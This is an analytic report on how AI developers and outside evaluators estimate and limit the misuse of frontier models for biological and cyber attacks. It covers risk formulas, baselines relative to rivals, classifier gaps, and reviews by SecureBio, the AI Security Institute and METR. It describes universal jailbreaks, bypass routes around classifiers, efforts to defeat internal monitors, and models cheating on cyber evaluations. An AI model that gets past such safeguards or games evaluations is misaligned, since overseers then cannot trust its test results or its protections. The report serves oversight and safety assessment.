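Estimates of the chance of a whole catastrophe vary far more. Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that range means 5 to 1,000 expected deaths in 2028. After seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the respondents agreed more closely,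 and the median among those who answered both surveys fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase adds at least 1,200 expected deaths per year. But the laboratory trial has since shown that a model with a high score on such a test may help a beginner very little, so the estimated increase could be much too large for the models of 2025.

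The forecasters also doubted that outbreak risk rises in proportion to laboratory success. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the safety case's formula, a fivefold increase in the chance of success means a fivefold increase in harm. The formula and the forecasts can be consistent, because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which help for novices would hardly affect. For the same reason, a developer can't put a survey estimate of total outbreak risk straight into a model of attacks by novices.

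### Requests, motives and other assumptions

The delay that red teamers measure depends on the requests they try to get answered. If their list of requests leaves out a step that attackers need help with, and the safeguards are weak there, the developer will overestimate the delay. The paper recommends that the list cover every stage of the work, in about the proportions a real attacker would need, and that the people who build the safeguards never see the list.

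For safety, red teamers may have to use milder substitutes for the most dangerous requests. The developer then has to show that its safeguards treat the substitutes and the real requests alike. A badly chosen list of test requests would hide gaps like the one in SecureBio's biology test, where most developers' products missed one topic.

The risk is harder still to estimate when people can cause a harm in many ways, because a list of those ways may never be complete. The authors suggest testing a few tasks for which the safeguards should be especially easy to get past. If testers can't get past the safeguards on those tasks, they probably can't on harder ones either.

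In the formula, the assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. In reality, it could also persuade someone that an attack is feasible, which would raise the number of attempts, or suggest a more harmful agent, which would raise the damage. Safeguards could lower the number of attempts by making people afraid of being caught. The authors accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think that cautious inputs can make up for each of them. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

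They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, provided that developers treat its output with care when a decision depends on the details. This is right for some uses of the model. In the worked example, the sixfold safeguards remove 92% of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the number of deaths per success, because those two inputs multiply every row equally. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards without settling those inputs, which are the hardest to estimate.

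The model is much less reliable for deciding whether the risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose experts' 90% ranges for the number of attempts and the damage per success each run from a tenth of their middle estimate to ten times it, on a logarithmic scale. If the two errors are independent, the middle estimate of the uplift with the sixfold safeguards is still 4.4, but the 90% range runs from about 0.2 to 115. The average is more than 30, because the very high values raise it much more than the low ones lower it. Expected deaths are an average, so they would be six times the limit, even though the developer's best guess for each input had put them just under it.

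### Anthropic's argument in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains an argument about the misuse of real products, with very few numbers. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so the main danger was a universal jailbreak that didn't make those answers much worse. Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

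Anthropic expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It knew of none since it introduced stronger classifiers in May 2025. It had found others privately, through outside testers and a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but those had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

In the worked example, having a jailbreak available on one day in ten would push the uplift above the limit of 5 deaths per year. Suppose attackers work at full speed on days when a jailbreak is available and at one sixth of that speed on other days. At one day in ten, they average a quarter of full speed, and the uplift is 6.7 deaths per year. At one day in five, it is 12.2. Anthropic's real risk could be far lower, since many jailbreaks made its models' answers worse, but readers can't tell whether one day in ten is acceptable without a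 limit and a model.

Anthropic also considered that an attacker might get dangerous help by finding or buying a private jailbreak, stealing the model, misusing a trusted customer's account, or asking only harmless-looking questions. Mostly on qualitative grounds, it judged these routes less likely than the use of a public jailbreak, though it considered it plausible that an attacker would find a private one. Among trusted customers, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users exempt from the classifiers. A few hundred other people were also exempt, as were government users with security clearances, and Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time.

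The company had good results from capability tests, but acknowledged that it was hard to estimate from them how much Claude would help someone through a real project lasting months. This was the weakest part of its argument. The company also acknowledged that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and need no further help, in which case it would be less confident in its safeguards.

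### When the safeguards were not running

The last claim in the example safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this had not been true of its own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on platforms used by the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report appeared about two months before that period ended, and Anthropic has since changed its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low".

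The danger was smaller than the number of conversations suggests, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and almost all of them were presumably doing the work Anthropic paid them for. But a small gap can matter a lot when the rest of the system is strong. In the worked example, the uplift would pass the limit if just over 1% of attempts went through a route with no safeguards. Another 1,000 hours of red teaming on the public product would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers were working there. To find it, the company had to check every place where people could use the model. In February it was regularly testing whether its classifiers blocked the same material on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but such tests evidently did not catch the gap on the contractor platforms.

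The change of rating is hard to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definition. He was discussing the report's rating for misaligned AI, but the same labels apply to biological weapons. If "very low" meant less than 1 additional expected death per year and "low" meant 1 to 10, readers could see how much the estimate had changed and argue about the evidence. Without such definitions, they know only that Anthropic became more worried about a period that was already over.

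### Models that estimate more than delay

Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI have proposed a more general method than the institute's. They start with a scenario and estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They estimate these first for a world with little or no AI, and then for attackers who use models with particular test scores. In their method, AI can therefore change the number of attempts and the damage as well as the chance of success.

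Experts give a range for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the total harm. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion", which is more useful for rare disasters than a single best guess. But if all the experts share a mistaken belief, the simulation will reproduce it.

The group has tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives separate results for AI's effect on attackers' success, the number of their attacks and their choice of targets. It also compares estimates from human experts with estimates from language models, which are far cheaper to obtain. Cybersecurity is a better place to begin than biology because attacks are common and cause financial losses that researchers can measure, so they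 can check a risk model's predictions against the next year's losses.

Biology offers few such corrections, and even the inputs about AI are unsettled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to set common numerical thresholds for developers, found the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across stages of the work. A model might save months of planning but barely help with cell culture. A single success curve hides this difference, which matters because one hard step can hold up the whole project. The paper identifies trials with human participants as the evidence most relevant to risk, but notes that they are not standardized.

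Such trials are also slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on past trials to predict a new AI model's uplift from its test scores. Researchers would run new human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift was high. This could keep the success curve in a safety case reasonably up to date. But the statistical model needs many past trials to learn from, and so few exist that its prediction for a much stronger AI model would be mostly guesswork.

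### Who accepts the remaining risk

No risk model can determine what the limit should be. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A regulator set that figure for every manufacturer. The example safety case takes the developer's limit as given, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a limit in expected deaths.

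*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the field of safety engineering, describes how other safety-critical industries have a "risk owner" who is accountable for residual risk and decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Developers of safety-critical systems would also have to document everything they did about that risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate acts as the risk owner.

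If that person accepts an uplift of 4.4 deaths per year, almost none of those deaths will be among the company's staff or customers. The people at risk have no part in the decision and can't object to a limit they have never seen. Publishing the limit would let them compare it with the risks that governments allow from aircraft or chemical plants. It would also make it harder for a developer to raise the limit after learning that a finished model exceeds it.

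## Comparing a model with what is already available

A developer can argue that it need not strengthen its safeguards because attackers can get similar help elsewhere, so most of the remaining risk would exist without its model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds, and *absolute risk* is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. For example, a researcher can find that one model helps novices more than another does without knowing the true chance of a biological attack.

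The result depends on the *baseline*, which is whatever the developer compares its model with. The AI Security Institute's risk formula leaves this choice open.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a known pathogen, and 20 of them would succeed with help from a new model that has no safeguards. The developer requires strong safeguards for any model that adds more than 10 successes. (All these numbers are invented.)

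| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes it adds | Strong safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Today's internet, without chatbots | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| Best downloadable model | 16 | 4 | No |
| A rival's closed model with weak safeguards | 19 | 1 | No |

The new model is equally capable in every row, but whether it needs strong safeguards depends on the comparison.

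Developers use several of these baselines. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines its novel-weapons threshold partly by what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, Amazon uses public research and existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft also counts downloadable models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used.

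If the comparison date is fixed, a model's rating can't fall just because a rival releases something dangerous. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, since no attacker today is limited to the tools of 2021. A company that wants to know what its next release would change should compare it with what attackers can use now. To measure how much danger AI has added overall, a government should choose a date before capable chatbots existed.

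A percentage increase can mislead, whatever the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers should therefore state the increase as the expected number of additional deaths or successful attacks.

### The argument for weaker safeguards

A developer that uses a rival's model as its baseline can argue as follows:

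1. Attackers can already get equivalent help from the rival's model.
2. They would use that model if this one refused.
3. Releasing this model with weaker safeguards therefore adds little risk.
4. Weaker safeguards are therefore acceptable.

To show that the help is equivalent, the developer has to measure both the rival model's abilities and its safeguards. This is difficult even for a developer's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, the developer may have to rely on public test results that aren't comparable with its own, and it may not be able to see safeguards such as account monitoring. Joint testing can help, such as the evaluations on which OpenAI and Anthropic have collaborated. But a developer under commercial pressure still has a reason to overestimate the rival's abilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

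Two models with the same test score can also differ in how much they help a beginner. In the laboratory trial, novices often missed the chatbots' mistakes. A model that makes fewer such mistakes could add a lot of risk even if an already available model answers the same questions.

The claim that attackers would switch is also doubtful. Williams and colleagues point out that some attackers may not know which model would help them most, or may find it hard to use. For instance, a downloadable model can require suitable hardware and some technical skill.

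Suppose that 60% of attackers would only try one famous chatbot, whose safeguards keep their success rate at 6 in 1,000, the same as with the internet. The other 40% use the rival's model and succeed 19 times in 1,000. The average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 19, or 11.2. If the famous chatbot loses its safeguards, everyone can reach 20 in 1,000. That adds 8.8 successes per 1,000, almost nine times the figure in the table, even though the rival's model was already available.

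An attacker might also use both models, planning the dangerous parts of a project with a weak model that refuses nothing and taking the harmless-looking technical problems to a stronger one. Williams and colleagues think two risky models together would probably give attackers more help than either gives alone.

If attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining the two, then weaker safeguards add little risk of this kind of misuse. They may still be unacceptable, because the rival could soon fix its model and leave the developer that relaxed its safeguards with the most dangerous product. A developer that relaxes its monitoring also catches fewer of the attackers who use its model. Finally, some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use unsafe products, whatever other products exist.

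### How small additions become large

Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by 4 in 1,000 over the best help already available. Every release passes the test, which allows an increase of up to 10 in 1,000, but together they raise the success rate from 6 to 46 in 1,000. If the companies had kept today's internet as a fixed baseline, the third model would have failed because the total increase would have reached 12 in 1,000.

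Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone noticing. A single company can have the same problem if it compares each new model only with its previous one.

Marginal risk can also understate the danger when several companies could each cause the same catastrophe. Readers discussed this problem in the comments on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). With only two developers, the chance would still be 96%, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. These marginal risks add up to only 9.6 points, so the three assessments together leave out most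 of the total risk.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

These problems are a reason to report absolute risk, measured from a fixed baseline, alongside marginal risk. Marginal risk is still useful. For example, if a developer has money for only one new safeguard, it makes sense to choose one that limits misuse of an ability attackers can't get elsewhere.

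### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI had added the idea that April. Its clause covers a rival that releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

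- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1, a downloadable Chinese model, refused only 5.6% of hazardous prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test. A product that refused 10% would be more protective on that measure. The real limit is therefore the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful.

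OpenAI also uses two baselines in one framework. It sets a model's biology rating by comparing the model with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release can't lower that rating. OpenAI can still respond to the release by reducing the safeguards that the rating requires.

Anthropic has changed its position twice. Its original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk itself. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

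Under the 2026 policy, the ASL-3 protections no longer depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

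Under its policy, Anthropic will also make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if the safeguard is much better than its own and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost.

Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

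| | How a rival's weak safeguards can affect the decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | OpenAI may require weaker safeguards | The three conditions above |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Anthropic may go ahead despite high industry-wide risk | ASL-3 protections stay, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning |
| Google, 2026 framework | Google may find the residual risk acceptable more easily | Google's overall judgement of the risk |

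Google's rule is the easiest to apply without anyone noticing because it counts rivals' models as one factor among many. Google may never have to identify when those models changed a decision, whereas a company that formally lowers a requirement has a specific change to announce.

### The race to the bottom and the case against acting alone

Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. The main objection to such clauses is that the least careful company ends up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose one developer removes its biology filters. OpenAI's condition would stop two other developers from lowering their safeguards below each other's, but it would still let both lower them until they are only slightly better than the first developer's.

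*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which companies count models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids this by requiring confirmation that the competitor has already released its model. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not, because it also applied when a competitor was about to pass a threshold.

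Other industries do compare new products with existing ones. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. That comparison pushes standards up because it uses the best existing systems, but comparing a model with its least protected rival lets standards fall. *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would excuse the laboratory just because neighbouring ones were equally careless.

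Anthropic replies that acting alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone ends up worse off.

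This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a biology filter. A company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier, whereas Anthropic's latest published classifier design costs little to run and rarely blocks ordinary users. Overcautious filters do drive away some biologists, who can turn to a competitor, but a company can address that by making its filters more accurate and vetting researchers. Anthropic's decision to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of competitors fits this difference in burden.

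For more expensive measures, the companies need a way to act together. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" and called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. A company that invokes a competitor clause has less reason to complain that such standards don't exist if it has done nothing to bring them about, so Anthropic's duty to report its advocacy is useful.

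### Models that anyone can download

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, change it and pass it on. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can't recall the copies.

Most safeguards on a hosted chatbot depend on the developer's control of the computers that run it. Someone with a private copy can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't monitor the conversations, ban the user or fix a jailbreak with an update. A company that hosts the model for others can still add filters and monitoring, which will stop some casual users, but a determined attacker can avoid that company.

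Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, because an attacker then has to supply knowledge the model never learned. An attacker may still do this by retraining the model or giving it the missing documents, and the removal may also make the model less useful to biologists. The case for publishing weights therefore has to rest mainly on the model's inability to help an attacker do harm, which means testing the model after modifying it in the ways an attacker could.

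It is hard to tell how close downloadable models are to the best closed ones in biology. Axios reported in July 2026 that downloadable models from China were closing the gap, but it was describing their general progress, and BioTIER measures refusals rather than ability. Closed models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test allow a rough estimate. If the best downloadable models were eight months behind in virology, they would now be at about GPT-5.5's level, above every virologist tested. If they were 20 months behind, they would be near o3, which still beat almost all of the virologists. Even then, no developer could control access to expert-level answers to laboratory questions, although the laboratory trial suggests that models of o3's generation gave beginners only modest practical help.

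Downloadable models limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In the invented example, the new model allows 14 more successes than today's internet does, and 10 of those would also be possible with a downloadable model. Safeguards on the new model can prevent any of those 10 only if the attacker wouldn't switch to a downloadable one. They matter most for the other four, and for abilities that no downloadable model has, such as serious help with novel weapons. If downloadable models catch up after eight months, the safeguards will have given governments and laboratories eight months to prepare.

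Protection against theft loses its value sooner. An attacker has little reason to steal a closed model if an equally capable one is free to download, so Google allows itself to match the security that others apply to similar models. This is one of the best uses of a marginal comparison, provided the models are equally capable.

The comparison is much more dangerous when developers use it to justify publishing weights. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could point to the other's and conclude that its own was not critical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers also shouldn't justify a new downloadable model by comparing it with their previous one. Each release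 would become the baseline for the next, and developers couldn't withdraw any of them, as they could a closed model with weak safeguards.

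## What outside evaluators can test

Anyone can study a model whose weights are public. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and most see only the product that any customer can use. A few evaluators get more, such as a version without filters or the company's unpublished analysis.

Outside evaluators measure what a model can do, try to defeat its safeguards, or review the developer's reasoning for releasing it. They can't answer some questions without the right access for the job, however good their tests are.

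### Levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can learn from it | What nobody outside can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the whole system responds to plain requests and to jailbreaks | Whether the version people use is protected |
| Version with filters off | How often the model itself refuses | Whether refusals would hold if someone got past the filters |
| Unsafeguarded version | What the model can do | Whether a low score means inability or refusal |
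| Logs of real use | What the monitors flagged and what staff did next | Whether monitoring works in practice |
| Internal documents and staff | How the developer weighed its evidence | Whether the developer left out unfavourable results |

Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capability. A high score on the public product is still informative, because it shows that the model has the ability and will use it for any customer. Evaluators also need ample computing power and a full record of each test. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable AI agents appeared to be. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which evaluators could easily miss if they saw only the final scores.

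Outside evaluators need several versions of the model to test its safeguards, because the public product shows only whether an attack gets past all of them together. They also need permission. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. If a company bans a tester after three hours, the tester has learned something about its monitoring but can't finish testing its filters.

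Someone reviewing the developer's reasoning may not need access to the model. They can find gaps in an argument by reading public documents, as Stein-Perlman did with OpenAI's framework. But to find out whether the company ignored a bad result, they have to see the unpublished results and talk to the staff who produced them.

### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release. SecureBio received several versions of the same underlying model. One had its biology classifiers switched off but kept its refusal training, another had no biology safeguards, and others had the full safeguards planned for the public product.

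The team ran question sets and longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. The team found no large increase in biological ability. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology troubleshooting and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

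The most important finding was that the early version with its classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on one benchmark of hazardous tasks, whereas earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in the same way had refused all of them. The model was also good at the tasks, since the version without safeguards scored 69.8%. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the immediate danger, but that a user might still be able to apply the help to something harmful.

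SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio ran the benchmark again.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biology safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full public safeguards, all versions | 100% |

SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

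An evaluator with access only to the public product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked every request in this benchmark throughout the assessment. The weakness would have mattered if someone had found a jailbreak for the classifiers or OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. The main remaining safeguard would then have been the model's own refusals, which had almost disappeared on these tasks.

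The case also shows that outside testing can change a product before release. OpenAI had a new version ready a week after it received the preliminary findings. OpenAI's staff might have caught the problem anyway, so this one case can't show how much outside testers add in general.

It is less clear whether the repair extends to other kinds of hazardous request. A developer can raise a refusal rate from 2% to 100% by restoring the model's general tendency to refuse help with dangerous biology, or by training it to recognise one kind of request. The score on this benchmark would be the same either way. To distinguish the two repairs, a tester would need hazardous tasks of a different kind that the early version had also failed to refuse. SecureBio has some protection against narrow repairs because it forbids companies to train on its tests, reports only summary scores, and keeps some tasks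 private. But a company that knows what subject a test covers can write its own training examples on that subject.

Something in the development of GPT-6.2 Astra removed refusals that its predecessors had, and the same cause may have weakened refusals on subjects that nobody tested. The benchmark also used fixed tasks instead of attackers who adapt, and SecureBio had only a week with the updated versions before its final report was due.

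### Government testing in the United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute has tested models before release since 2024, when it worked with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. As a government body, it can use secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack, which private evaluators usually can't access.

The AI Security Institute's work on safeguards relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Microsoft. In February 2026, the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS noted that this came a month after long testing had found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's best classifiers. Evaluators who invent new attacks can therefore find weaknesses that many more hours of testing with familiar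 methods might miss. In July, the institute described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. In October, it reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for downloadable protein models, but that people might be able to undo it by training the models further.

In December, the AI Security Institute reported a test of capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no weakness planted for the model to find. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model able to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

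The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for both models. OpenAI had set that rating itself, partly with its own tests, so a similar finding from a government team using a different test makes it more believable. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs of the newer model, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. All 12 runs succeeded, so the 95% lower bound on the model's success rate is about 78%, but only for this network under these conditions.

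Those conditions favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. OpenAI's Critical level involves finding and using unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and a test on one simulated network is limited evidence that a model can do that. The test supports OpenAI's decision to treat the models as very dangerous. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't help anyone judge the safeguards that OpenAI relied on when it released them.

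The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. The Zero Energy result illustrates one reason. A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a safety certificate would have to cover every important way of misusing the released product.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

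The nonprofit METR has several times reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about AI that might sabotage its developer or speed up AI research. These reviews don't cover misuse by customers, but they are among the most detailed public examples of an outsider checking a developer's argument against internal evidence. An evaluator could review a case for biology safeguards in the same way.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was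 small and the questions were too coarse.

The next review went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

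METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it did not show readers how close the estimate was to two.

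METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can see much less of the evidence than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

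Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what was redacted, but they can't check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions. This is a serious limit because METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

Even so, the review was more than a formality, because Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement about whether its models had crossed a threshold while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's published scores don't show whether each of its biology safeguards passed its threshold comfortably or barely. A reviewer with the same kind of access, in this case to the full Safeguards Report, could tell the public without revealing how the safeguards work.

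### What makes an evaluator independent

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves and keep doing so over time.

Four practical questions reveal much of this:

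- Who pays, and can the payment depend on the result?
- Who chooses the tests?
- Who decides what the public may read?
- How much time do the evaluators get?

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. METR took no money from Anthropic and reached its own conclusions, but did not control which evidence it could publish. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of government institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

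The main attempt at a common standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for calling an assessment independent. The evaluator must have enough technical access, at least to send the model any query and ideally to see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the assessment's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to record how far they met these conditions.

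SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and reviewed its GPT-6.2 Astra assessment against it. The public facts allow a rough comparison.

| Condition | What happened with GPT-6.2 Astra | How well it meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Versions with full safeguards, without classifiers and without any biology safeguards | Well above the minimum |
| Time | 18 days from first access to final report, 7 of them with the updated versions | Enough for automated tests, short for sustained attacks |
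| Method | OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, and SecureBio made the decisions | Met |
| Payment | SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs on some projects but never lets it depend on results, and its policy is to disclose funding in every public report | Met if SecureBio followed its policy |
| Publication | SecureBio published its own account, including the 2.1% result, on December 2 | Met, but 15 days after release |

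The main weakness is lack of time. In 2024, the AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, while expert attacks and trials with human participants can take several weeks. SecureBio had 18 days, up from the eight it had with GPT-5.5 in April. But some of the universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers took one person dozens of hours to find, and a small team can't do many searches that long in 18 days while also running its other tests.

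The delay in publication limits who can use the findings. OpenAI had them before it made its decision, but customers and governments that rely on public reports learned of them two weeks after the model went on sale.

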